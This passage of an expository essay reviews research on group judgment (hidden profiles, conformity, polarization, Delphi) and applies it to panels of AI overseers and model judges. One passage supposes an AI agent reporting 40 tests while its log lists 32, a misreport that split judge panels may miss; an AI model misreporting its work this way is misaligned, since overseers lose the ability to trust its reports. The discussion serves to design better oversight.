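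Chance explains part of this. If each of seven people has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all seven know has a 97 percent chance of coming up, compared with 40 percent for a fact that only one knows. Memory adds to the imbalance. In an experiment that paid people for choosing well, *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* traced most failures to mistakes in recalling facts. Other members usually corrected a mistake about a shared fact, but nobody could correct a mistake about a private one. Both problems should be smaller for judges who write down what they found while the material is in front of them.

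Even complete sharing does not guarantee a good decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Most still failed to pick the best candidate, because they judged facts that supported their first choice to be better evidence than facts that contradicted it. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) estimated that this bias alone would make almost half of groups fail, even if they shared all their information. Learning the other members' preferences early makes decisions even worse.

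### Hidden profiles in language models

Language models have the same difficulty, but they struggle much more with sharing facts than with using them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four copies of a model must choose among three places of refuge. One copy knows that the water is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Each fact sounds manageable alone, but together they rule out the bridge. Two other facts, about a supply truck and a fire, together rule out the tunnel to East Town. That leaves North Hill, which looks like the worst choice from the facts given to all four copies.

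Li and colleagues tested 15 models in groups whose members each held part of the facts. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1 percent of the time on average, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time. The best groups, made of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent. Li and colleagues also gave three tasks to human groups. People were right 12.5 percent of the time before discussion and 38.5 percent after it, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from less than 1 percent before discussion to 23 percent after it, compared with 73 percent when it had all the facts.

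The averages do not show how often panels fail in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only tasks that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only its own share of them. All 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison of different ways to share facts, which Li and colleagues ran on 18 of the tasks, is more informative.

| How four copies of a model shared their facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
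|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every copy discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the last condition, the program attached each copy's facts to its first message. The models then almost always found the right answer, so they had failed in free discussion because the decisive facts never came up. Telling models to share everything was less effective. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 reached 47 percent on the three tasks that people had also tried.

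In the structured exchange, the copies did not have to share everything they knew. For two rounds, each copy stated one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Asking for a reason against the leading option probably matters, because in a hidden profile the private facts count against that option. Other tasks may not show as large an improvement, however. After free discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent on the full benchmark but only 17 percent on these 18 tasks, which left unusually large room for improvement.

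Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 11 percent after five rounds to 23 percent after fifteen, then fell to 13 percent after twenty. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues tested only a handful of tasks at each of these sizes.

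### Panels that read the same material

Many panels of AI overseers have no private facts to pool. The three GPT-5.5 runs that check a proof for TCSAlgBench all read the same proof, and the seven code reviewers all have the same code. Meyen and colleagues make the same point about radiologists who examine a single X-ray. If the image is poor, it misleads all of them, and discussion cannot recover what it failed to show. In the worst case, their opinions together are worth no more than one.

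The theorems imply that such a panel would have nothing to discuss, because they assume that everyone draws every correct conclusion from the evidence. Real judges miss some of those conclusions. All seven reviewers could see the line that divides by the number of items, but only one saw what was wrong with it. An argument can therefore help people who read the same material by pointing to something they missed. This is more likely if the judges know different things. For example, a referee who works in a neighboring field may recognize that a step in a proof contradicts a known result.

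Copies of one model share the same training and transcript, so they will all miss a fault that the model can't recognize. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control communication between models in hidden-profile tasks, warns that their discussions may only duplicate what one model could do with a good prompt.

Overseers have different evidence when they have different access. One may run the code while another reads the logs and a third interviews the developers. OpenAI's four outside assessors come closer to this than most panels. Organizers can also give judges different evidence by accident, when they split an AI agent's record because it is too long for one judge. If the agent reports 40 tests in one part and the log in another part lists 32, each judge may find nothing wrong. Their vote will then be unanimous, and they will notice the missing tests only if they also share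 what they read.

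## How people revise after seeing others' votes or reasons

Sharing what each judge has read helps only if the other judges consider it. People sometimes change a verdict because a colleague has shown them something, but they may also change it because they dislike being the only one who disagrees, or because they think a majority is reason enough. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these reasons since the 1950s.

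### One person against the rest

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on the subject. Each group had seven to nine male students, but only one was a real participant. The others worked for Asch. On each of 18 trials, every student said aloud which of three lines on a card matched a line on another card. On 12 of the trials, the students working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who did the task without pressure made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

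The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time. About a quarter never did, and some did on nearly every trial.

The number of opponents mattered only up to a point. Participants gave wrong answers 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three. With larger majorities, up to fifteen people, the rate stayed between 31 and 37 percent. Ignoring the additional votes makes more sense if later speakers were copying earlier ones than if the votes were independent, in which case the fifteenth would be as good evidence as the first. Many of the participants who gave in told Asch they had done so despite suspecting that later speakers were copying.

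When one other person gave the right answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when one group member broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. This dissenter offered no evidence for the correct line, so breaking the unanimity must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making participants feel free to disagree.

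Participants lost that support if the ally changed sides. In another version, a partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 participants never gave in during those trials. When the partner then joined the majority, participants yielded about as often as people who had faced a unanimous group from the start. Errors rose less when the partner left the room instead. The two dissenters on the code panel may depend on each other in the same way. If one switches after the first exchange, the other would face the second exchange alone against six.

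Researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, part of a psychology textbook, reports that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s and varies across cultures, but remains considerable wherever researchers have looked for it.

### Fitting in, or treating others as evidence

Asch's participants gave different reasons for yielding. Some decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others did not want to spoil his results, or feared that their disagreement revealed a defect they had to hide. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) divided these pressures into normative influence, which leads people to do what others expect of them, and informational influence, which leads them to accept what others say as evidence about the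 world.

Participants in Asch's classroom faced strong informational pressure. People hardly ever misjudge these lines, so a participant had good reason to think that each of the others was right at least 99 times in 100. If his own judgment was no more reliable than theirs, the log-odds rule implies that he was almost certainly the one who had made a mistake. Deutsch and Gerard remark that a person with closed eyes might safely bet his life on such a unanimous verdict, but Asch's participants had to weigh it against what they saw.

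To separate the two influences, they repeated the experiment with 101 students at New York University. Some students sat with three actors and answered aloud. Others sat between partitions in groups of four, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed the other three students' answers. A hidden assistant controlled the lights, and each student in the group believed that he or she was number three. Every student judged two series of 18 trials, one with the lines in view and one from memory. In each series, the answers they heard or saw from the others were wrong on 12 trials.

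Students followed the wrong majority 7.08 times on average when they answered face to face and 5.92 times when they answered anonymously, so anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. Asch's control participants had made far less than one error each, which suggests that most of the majority's influence remained. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that the anonymous students were using the others' answers as evidence. They compare this to a person who doubts a judgment after a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result, a case in which the wish to please others plays no part.

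The separation was imperfect, because many students did not realize that nobody could identify their answers. Better anonymity might have reduced the errors further. But in another version, Deutsch and Gerard told anonymous students that they were competing with 19 other groups, and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Copying a wrong answer could only hurt the group's score, yet students did so 12.47 times on average, more than twice as often as without the prize. Seven of the fifteen said, unprompted, that they had felt an obligation to the others. The prize may also have convinced students that the others were trying hard, which would make their answers better evidence. Still, people clearly use others' answers as evidence even when anonymous, and they seem able to feel the wish to fit in too when they think of themselves as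 a team.

Deutsch and Gerard also asked some students to write down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. This reduced errors much more than anonymity did.

| What students did before seeing the others' answers | Errors face to face | Errors when anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased each answer after the trial | Not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.67 | 1.37 |
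| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

A panel's blind round probably has a similar effect. But the majority in this experiment was wrong on every trial that counted, so keeping a first answer always looked like good judgment. A reviewer who has recorded a mistaken verdict may be just as reluctant to follow colleagues who are right. Letting reviewers erase their first answers might be a compromise, because the erasable pad protected students from some of the pressure but left them freer to change their answers than paper did. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that students with an unsigned sheet still felt that somebody might read it.

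Doubt also made students easier to influence. They made more errors when judging the lines from memory than with the lines in view, and those who started with the memory series made more errors across both series (5.71 against 4.12). Giving in on the hard trials apparently made it easier to give in on the easy ones.

### Positions, arguments, or both

Conformity moves people toward the rest of their group, but discussion can also move a whole group beyond its original average. James Stoner found this in 1961 when he asked people to advise characters who faced a risky choice. In a later dilemma of this kind, Helen earns a living writing westerns and has an idea for a serious novel. People name the lowest chance of success at which she should attempt it, and they usually accept a lower chance after discussing the case. On other dilemmas, discussion makes people more cautious, as when Roger,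 a father of two, is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Both effects are called group polarization, the tendency of discussion to strengthen whichever way a group already leans.

Simple averaging cannot explain a shift in the group's average. If three people would accept chances of 3, 4 and 5 in 10, and all of them move to the middle, the average is still 4. For it to fall to 3, something has to push the whole group in one direction.

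Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed persuasive-arguments theory, according to which people shift when they hear reasons they had not thought of, even if they never learn where anyone else stands. Suppose there are six good reasons for Helen to write the novel and two against it. Three people have each thought of one reason against it and two reasons for it that the others have not thought of, and all three favor the novel. In discussion, each of them can hear four new reasons for it but at most one new reason against it, and so favors it more strongly.

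According to social comparison theory, people shift because they want to compare well with others. Many people who advise Helen to be bold believe they are bolder than average. When they learn that others are just as bold, they move further in the direction they admire. In this account, learning the others' positions is enough to cause the shift, even if nobody gives a reason.

The two theories led researchers to compare sharing answers with sharing arguments, the comparison an organizer of overseers would want. In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, Myers, Wong and Murdoch (1971) divided 138 students into 30 groups, mostly of five people, and gave them six dilemmas. Three usually drew bold advice and three drew cautious advice. In ten groups, the students went around the circle and stated only their answers. Another ten groups discussed each dilemma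 for up to three minutes but were told not to reveal their answers. The last ten stated their answers and then discussed the dilemma.

| What the students exchanged | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Positions only | 0.33 |
| Arguments only | 0.96 |
| Positions, then arguments | 0.53 |

The shift is measured in steps of one chance in ten and is the sum of the move toward risk on the bold dilemmas and the move toward caution on the others. All three shifts were statistically significant, so positions alone can move people, and so can arguments alone. Arguments had a larger effect on average, but the differences among the three shifts were not significant, so the experiment cannot show that arguments move people more.

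Arguments often reveal the votes behind them, so Myers and colleagues had the students guess one another's first answers after the discussions. Their guesses were off by 0.84 steps in the groups that had stated their answers and by 2.11 in the groups that had exchanged only arguments. Guesses about people in other groups would have been off by 2.39, so the arguments revealed little about individual answers. But they did reveal how the group as a whole leaned. At first, students had thought their peers were less bold than themselves on the bold dilemmas. Three minutes of argument corrected this belief about as well as hearing everyone's answers did, though Myers and colleagues could not tell whether the correction caused the shift or followed from it.

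Students in the discussion groups spoke as well as listened, and people who put an argument into their own words tend to convince themselves of it. Overseers who only read one another's arguments might therefore change their views less.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates that brought together subgroups with opposing views. As the paper interprets it, social comparison theory predicts that discussion will widen the gap between the subgroups, while persuasive-arguments theory predicts that discussion will narrow it because each side hears reasons it had not considered. The gap narrowed greatly, and it narrowed more on less popular topics, where people had presumably heard fewer of the arguments before. The difference between topics is better evidence for persuasive-arguments theory than the narrowing itself, because ordinary conformity would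 also bring the subgroups closer together.

The best evidence for social comparison comes from experiments without discussion. In one that Myers published in 1978, some people saw others' answers before giving their own, and the rest did not. Those who saw the answers gave bolder advice on the bold dilemmas and more cautious advice on the cautious ones, although they saw no reasons for those answers.

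A defender of persuasive-arguments theory can reply that people infer reasons from a position. Two experiments with 122 students, in *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice*, suggest that people admire an extreme choice because they assume the person who made it had persuasive reasons. Someone reading a vote count could likewise assume that five approvals reflect five sets of reasons, even if all five reviewers had run the same tests.

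The dispute peaked in 1977, when Sanders and Baron argued that comparison with others gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments are enough to explain the shift. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* cites it for the judgment that both theories have held up over time.

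That ranking may not hold for a particular panel. The effect of an argument depends on whether the reader has already thought of it, and the effect of a count depends on how lopsided it is, so an average over many experiments reflects the arguments and counts the experimenters chose to supply. Influence also depends on the question. Arguments tend to dominate on matters of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, while comparison with others' positions has more influence on matters of value, such as how long the sentence should be. Whether code crashes on an empty order is a matter of fact, but whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt is closer to a matter of value, so judges of such replies may be more inclined to follow a count.

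Polarization is sometimes justified. If two reviewers have independent evidence and each is 70 percent sure that the code is faulty, together they should be about 84 percent sure. The added confidence is a mistake if the second reviewer's reason only repeats the first one's, or if each becomes more certain merely because the other agrees.

### When people learn the votes first

In the 1971 experiment, students shifted less when they stated their answers before the discussion than when they only discussed. That difference could be due to chance, but later research gives a stronger reason to worry about showing votes first. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments with hidden profiles, tasks that a group can solve only by pooling its members' facts.

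*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt simulated a group discussion in their first three experiments. Participants read part of the information about several job candidates. Some also read made-up reports of which candidates the other members of their group preferred. Everyone then read the information that the other members had received, which gave them what they needed to identify the best candidate.

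Participants who knew the others' preferences chose the best candidate less often. A memory test suggested that they had paid less attention to the information from the other members, and that this accounted for their worse decisions.

The first two experiments ruled out two other explanations, that participants were simply defending their own first choice more vigorously and that the preferences had overloaded them with information. In the third experiment, one of the other members supposedly preferred the right candidate, but knowing the members' preferences still made participants' decisions worse. Asch found that one ally frees people from a majority, but his participants could already see the right answer and needed only the confidence to say it. The people choosing a candidate had to find the answer in the material, and an ally's vote did not make them read it more carefully.

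In the fourth experiment, 180 students met face to face in 60 groups of three and chose among three job candidates. Groups that began by exchanging preferences were far less likely to choose the best candidate, and they again paid less attention to the information in the discussion. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90 percent of group discussions start with an exchange of preferences.

These experiments are good evidence that a vote count can do harm even when the arguments come with it and a judge is free to ignore the count. In the simulated discussions, participants in both conditions received the same facts, but those who also saw the others' preferences made less use of those facts. Suppose a code reviewer learns that five of six colleagues approved the code before reading their six reports, only one of which mentions empty orders. If the reviewer thinks the question is nearly settled, they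 may skim past that sentence and learn little beyond the count.

How much accuracy a judge loses by following the vote count and skimming the reasons depends on the items. Hidden-profile tasks are designed to mislead people, but on ordinary items most first verdicts may be right, so such a judge will often be right too. The errors are concentrated on items where the majority is wrong, which is where careful reading matters most.

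The order in which overseers see votes and arguments may also be important. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt revealed the preferences before participants read the others' information, so their results are not evidence that a vote count does the same harm to someone who has already read the arguments.

### Grant reviewers who saw other scores

Most of these participants were students, and experienced professionals might be harder to sway. Institutions that rely on expert reviewers differ in what they let them see. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration discuss a question in an open meeting and then vote by pressing hidden buttons, while the journal *Science* lets reviewers read one another's reports before finalizing their own.

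*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment in a real grant competition. The researchers recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals for computational research on health problems. The reviewers worked online and did not know who the applicants or the other reviewers were. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, a reviewer saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, supposedly from other reviewers, and could then change the first score. The researchers invented the range and always set it entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers saw no comments or reasons. The organizers based the awards on the first scores alone to avoid affecting the real competition.

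Reviewers changed their scores in 47 percent of cases. In a control condition, where reviewers saw only their own scores again, none of the 30 reviews changed. With so few control reviews, the true rate of spontaneous change could still be as high as about 10 percent, but that is far below 47. All but one of the changes went toward the invented scores, and 87 percent of all changes were by a single point. The competition was close enough that only two of the six winners would still have won if the revised scores had counted.

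The direction of the pressure made no clear difference to reviewers who had given a middling score, but reviewers lowered very high scores 64 percent of the time and raised very low ones only 24 percent of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers worried more about praising a bad proposal than about missing a good one. Another possibility is that a reviewer who gives a very low score has usually found a specific fault, and someone else's higher score does not remove it. If code reviewers behave the same way, the one who found the crash would stick to their verdict, while those who approved the code without finding anything would be easier to persuade.

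Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than male reviewers, especially in fields with few women, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. Neither difference reflected better reviewing as the study measured it, by how close a first score came to the average of the other reviewers' scores. In Becker's networks, groups improved because the more accurate people changed their estimates less. If the reviewers who change their scores least are merely the most eminent, an exchange may give them extra weight without making the panel more accurate.

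A label attributed the invented scores either to life scientists in a similar field or to data scientists. Reviewers responded equally often to scores from their own discipline and from the other one. Statistically, an outsider's score should usually count for more, because people in the same field are more likely to make the same mistakes. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* mentions research by Yaniv and his students suggesting that people do not seem to realize how much less they learn from the opinions of others like themselves. A panel that receives a vote count together with its members' backgrounds may therefore fail to correct for shared errors.

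### Influence without a test of accuracy

The organizer of a panel wants to know how often an exchange corrects mistakes and how often it introduces them. These experiments are poorly suited to measuring this because of where the others' views came from and the kinds of questions people answered.

| Task | The others' views | The right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines | Scripted, and wrong on every trial that counted | Obvious |
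| Advising Helen or Roger | Real | None exists |
| Choosing a job candidate in a simulated discussion | Invented | Known, but hard to see from the first facts |
| Choosing a job candidate face to face | Real | Known, but hard to see from the first facts |
| Scoring grant proposals | Invented | Unknown |

Asch's experiments show that people yield to a majority, but not how often yielding would be a mistake among honest colleagues. When the experimenter scripts a wrong majority, every participant who follows it makes an error. On a real panel, following the majority would usually help. Among seven independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, one who disagrees with the other six is wrong almost 99 percent of the time.

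Invented feedback creates a similar difficulty even when it isn't deliberately wrong. As Cognition and Culture points out, real advice close to a person's own judgment is evidence that the judgment is right, but advice made up by an experimenter is not. The grant reviewers who moved toward the invented scores may have followed a policy that would have improved their judgments if the scores had been real. Nobody can tell, because Teplitskiy and colleagues had no independent measure of the proposals' quality.

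## Delphi and nominal group studies of written feedback

Research on Delphi and the nominal group technique is more useful to someone organizing a panel. In both procedures, people answer a question, learn some of what others think, and answer again. Researchers have often tested both procedures on questions whose answers they could look up.

### The two procedures

Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s to find out what experts think without holding a meeting. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) complains that people in meetings tend to follow whoever talks most, and cites Asch's experiments as evidence of the pressure to conform. A typical Delphi exercise has four steps.

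1. Each panelist answers a questionnaire alone. Panelists never learn who gave which answer.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range that contains the middle half of them. The count passes between panelists at this step, and so do any reasons the facilitator has collected.
3. Each panelist answers again. The facilitator may repeat the feedback and the revision until the answers stop changing.
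4. The facilitator combines the final answers, usually by taking their mean or median.

The original design collected reasons mainly from the panelists who disagreed with the rest. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organizer invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend it or reconsider, then shows these defenses to the whole panel. On the code panel, the two dissenters would have to explain themselves, and the other five would read about the empty orders. This rule collects the reasons that most panelists are least likely to have thought of. It also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, because a dissenter who adopts the majority's answer has nothing to write.

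André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven devised the nominal group technique around 1970 for people who can meet. The technique has four steps, and *Qualitative Research*, a guide to consensus methods in health research, notes that some people call it an expert panel.

1. The members sit together and silently write down their ideas or judgments.
2. They take turns stating one item each, and the facilitator adds it to a list that everyone can see, until nobody has anything new.
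3. The group discusses each item. Reasons pass between members at this step.
4. Each member rates or ranks the items in private, and the facilitator tallies the votes. Some groups then look at the tally, discuss it and vote again, so the count passes between them too.

The group is called "nominal" because its members are a group in name only while they write. Some researchers also use "nominal group" for people who never interact, where someone averages their answers.

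Members receive information in a different order in the two procedures. A nominal group listing possible faults in the code would hear "it crashes on an empty order" before anybody votes. A Delphi panelist usually gets the vote count before the reasons or together with them, and Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who know others' preferences pay less attention to the facts. However, a nominal group loses this advantage when it has to estimate a number, because members reveal their first estimates as soon as they take turns.

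Many Delphi exercises have not given panelists one another's reasons. Dalkey (1968) wrote in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the feedback in RAND's experiments usually consisted of statistical summaries. In *Delphi*, a 1991 review, Rowe, Wright and Bolger argued that such limited feedback defeats much of the method's purpose. It may protect panelists from some of the harmful effects of meetings, but it also keeps them from learning anything from one another.

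### Accuracy against averaging and discussion

In 1968, Dalkey tested Delphi on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind an almanac can answer. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

Movement toward the median alone cannot explain that improvement. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people estimate 60, 80, 90, 120 and 150. The median is 90. If everyone moves halfway toward it, the estimates become 75, 85, 90, 105 and 120, and the median is still 90. It changes only if the person in the middle moves or somebody crosses it, and seeing the median gives nobody a reason to do either. The same is true of verdicts, since dissenters who join a majority do not change its verdict. If a panel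 improves, some members must therefore have used something besides the summary, such as knowledge they overlooked the first time. Dalkey's data fit this explanation. How far students moved depended on their distance from both the true answer and the median, perhaps because people with poor answers often knew that they were guessing.

Dalkey also found that a group's average error in the first round rose linearly with the spread of its answers, so wide disagreement was a useful sign of a poor estimate. In RAND's experiments, the spread usually shrank with every round, so an organizer who wants to use it as a warning should record it before sending any feedback.

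Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi's accuracy in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). The last row of the table comes from *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog's summary of their review.

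| Delphi compared with | Studies favoring Delphi | Ties | Studies favoring the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the answers of people who do not interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Free discussion | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Nominal groups | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This record is better than Sackman's verdict suggests, at least against the two simplest alternatives. But a tally of studies, like a tally of judges, gives every entry equal weight. A small experiment counts as much as a large one, and the size of the difference is left out.

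In a 1973 experiment that went against Delphi, David Gustafson and colleagues asked people to estimate likelihoods under four procedures. Some people worked alone, and others discussed the question before estimating. The Delphi groups wrote down estimates, received written feedback and estimated again, while the nominal groups wrote down estimates, talked and estimated again. The nominal groups were the most accurate. The Delphi groups were the least accurate, worse even than the people who worked alone.

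The nominal groups may have done best because they heard one another's reasons, but they also met face to face, knew who had said what and could ask questions. Their advantage over the groups that only talked is easier to interpret, because the main difference was that the nominal groups wrote down an estimate first. This supports having a blind round, whatever the judges exchange after it.

The larger record is just as hard to interpret. When a Delphi panel beats an average of separate answers, its members have had a second chance to think, seen other people's numbers and sometimes read their reasons, and any of these could have helped. When it beats a free discussion, the panel also had anonymity and more time, and nobody could dominate it. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups forecast real sales using four methods, including Delphi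 and one called "Dictator." All four were more accurate than the average of the members' earlier forecasts, which were biased. Averaging cannot remove a bias that most people share.

In their review, Rowe and Wright criticize laboratory studies for failing to control the kind of feedback and the panelists' expertise, and they urge researchers to study how individual panelists change their judgments. A few experiments have studied this by varying only what panelists received between rounds.

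### Numbers, reasons or neither

At RAND, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested two ways of adding information to the usual summary, the median and quartiles. Each time, people answered 20 general-knowledge questions and could revise their answers after the feedback. More detailed percentiles did not improve accuracy over the median and quartiles, but adding a relevant fact to them did. The added fact also led people to change more answers.

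The fact is similar to an argument, and this result suggests that panelists gain more from new evidence than from more detail about one another's opinions. But the experimenters chose relevant facts, while a panelist's reason may be irrelevant or wrong, so the experiment tested argument under ideal conditions.

In Rowe and Wright's own experiment, *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), groups forecast economic and political events. They then reconsidered their forecasts with no feedback, with statistics, or with reasons but no averages. Accuracy rose in all three conditions. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes were more likely to bring them closer to the truth. This is useful to an organizer because the panel loses less of its original disagreement for each error it corrects.

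Reconsidering an answer does not always improve it. Gürçay and colleagues' participants did not improve when they reconsidered alone, and Teplitskiy and colleagues' control reviewers did not change any of their scores. The effect may depend on the type of question. Someone who thinks again about an election may remember a relevant poll, but someone who has no idea how tall a building is probably won't learn anything useful by thinking for another minute.

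In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) again compared no feedback, statistics and reasons. This time, according to Gürçay and colleagues' summary, both statistics and reasons improved accuracy over no feedback. Panelists also tended to move toward the majority. Moving toward a majority that is usually right can improve accuracy even if nobody learns why it is right, so the result is not evidence that reasons are necessary.

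These experiments tested reasons in place of a summary. An organizer may prefer to send both, but there is little evidence on that. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best, in which a Delphi group that received reasons and statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics, but on just one of the two questions.

In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts or does it simply induce consensus?* (2011), Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues had panelists forecast Australian rules football matches. Panelists who were less confident than the others were more likely to change their forecasts. Because an unlikely team sometimes wins, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the expectations of expert pundits instead of the results.

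Reasons may have a different effect when panelists also see numbers. In the 1996 experiment, the panelists who read reasons saw no average, so a reason could sway them only if they found it convincing. When panelists see both, the majority's reasons can also give those already inclined to go along with the majority a justification for doing so. This is consistent with an experiment on advice by Von Swol and Sniezek (2005), which Bolger and colleagues cite. People accepted advice much more readily when it came with reasons, and written reasons had more effect than reasons given face to face.

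If reasons do have this effect, people who receive only reasons should keep more of their disagreement than people who receive reasons and numbers. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, tested this in a real Delphi study. Experts rated several items in two sections of a questionnaire. Before they rated the items again, one group received the other experts' reasons, and another received both reasons and summary statistics.

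The experts in both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount. But in the second section of the questionnaire, agreement developed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who had read only reasons. The statistics therefore seem to have affected the direction of the changes. Without them, experts who found different arguments persuasive could move further apart. This would make consensus harder to reach, but it may help an organizer who wants to know where a panel is unsure.

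More experts dropped out of the group that received both kinds of feedback. This complicates the comparison, because dissenters are more likely than others to leave a Delphi panel when many people leave. If that happened here, agreement in this group could have persisted partly because the people who disagreed had left. In the third round, the experts said they would prefer to receive both reasons and statistics, though they tended to find the reasons somewhat more useful. Their preference is relevant to recruitment, but it does not show which feedback produces better judgments, because Meijering and Tobi did not measure accuracy.

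### Whether people read the reasons closely

In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) defend the use of reasons. They accept that Delphi panelists still feel some pressure to conform, because they want to fit in and because they assume a majority must know something. In their view, a visible consensus can override a minority that is right, and panelists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. They blame the way panels collect and read reasons more than the use of reasons. When a reason is short and shallow, readers have little to evaluate and fall back on the numbers.

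Bolger and Wright argue that a panel's answer improves only if people who are further from the truth change their answers more than people who are closer to it, and mostly in the right direction. People tend to give their own opinion too much weight, so they often fail to change when they should. Those who do change need some clue to where the truth lies, and the majority view is a misleading clue whenever it is wrong. Bolger and Wright propose asking panelists for much fuller reasoning, passing that reasoning on, and having every panelist evaluate all of it, including the reasons for unpopular answers.

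For the code panel, this would mean asking the reviewer who objected to "too short" code what was missing, and asking the five who approved to respond to the claim about empty orders before they voted again. Wright and Rowe (2011), in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider review. They judge a change of opinion most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied, its minority is protected from pressure, information flows easily, and readers can evaluate the reasoning behind the advice.

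In a 2023 experiment, Bolger and colleagues tested part of this proposal by asking 252 people to make ten yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would face a vote of no confidence. Participants then read other people's reasons, always with a two-to-one majority against their own answer. The researchers considered many of these reasons quite persuasive, especially by the standards of ordinary Delphi panels.

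Even so, people changed just over one answer in ten at most. They changed slightly fewer in simulated groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then slightly more as the groups grew to 19. Neither group size nor the variety of reasons in the group detectably affected improvement. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more answers, but people who started out less confident did not, unlike in the football study.

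Overall, helpful and harmful changes roughly balanced out. Helpful changes were more common on most questions, but harmful ones were far more common on one.

The study's design made a net improvement difficult. Most participants started out right on eight of the ten questions, and anyone who started out right then faced a majority for the wrong answer. Suppose 65 of 100 people start out right and everyone has a one-in-ten chance of changing their answer. On average, 6.5 people will go from right to wrong and only 3.5 from wrong to right. The two kinds of change would balance only if people who started out wrong changed almost twice as often as those who started out right. Because the changes did balance in the study, the participants seem to have had some ability to tell when the opposing majority was right, though not enough to produce a net gain. On a real panel with the same starting accuracy,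 most people who faced an opposing majority would have been wrong, and the same behavior might have helped.

The reasons may not have provided that ability. People who started with wrong answers may simply have had weaker grounds for them, and the experiment had no group that only took a second look at its answers. Bolger and colleagues suspect that many participants judged the reasons in a way that let them keep their first answer. The forecasts also allowed only "yes" or "no," so nobody could move partway. Real Delphi panels usually show more change, perhaps because most use scales with more than two points.

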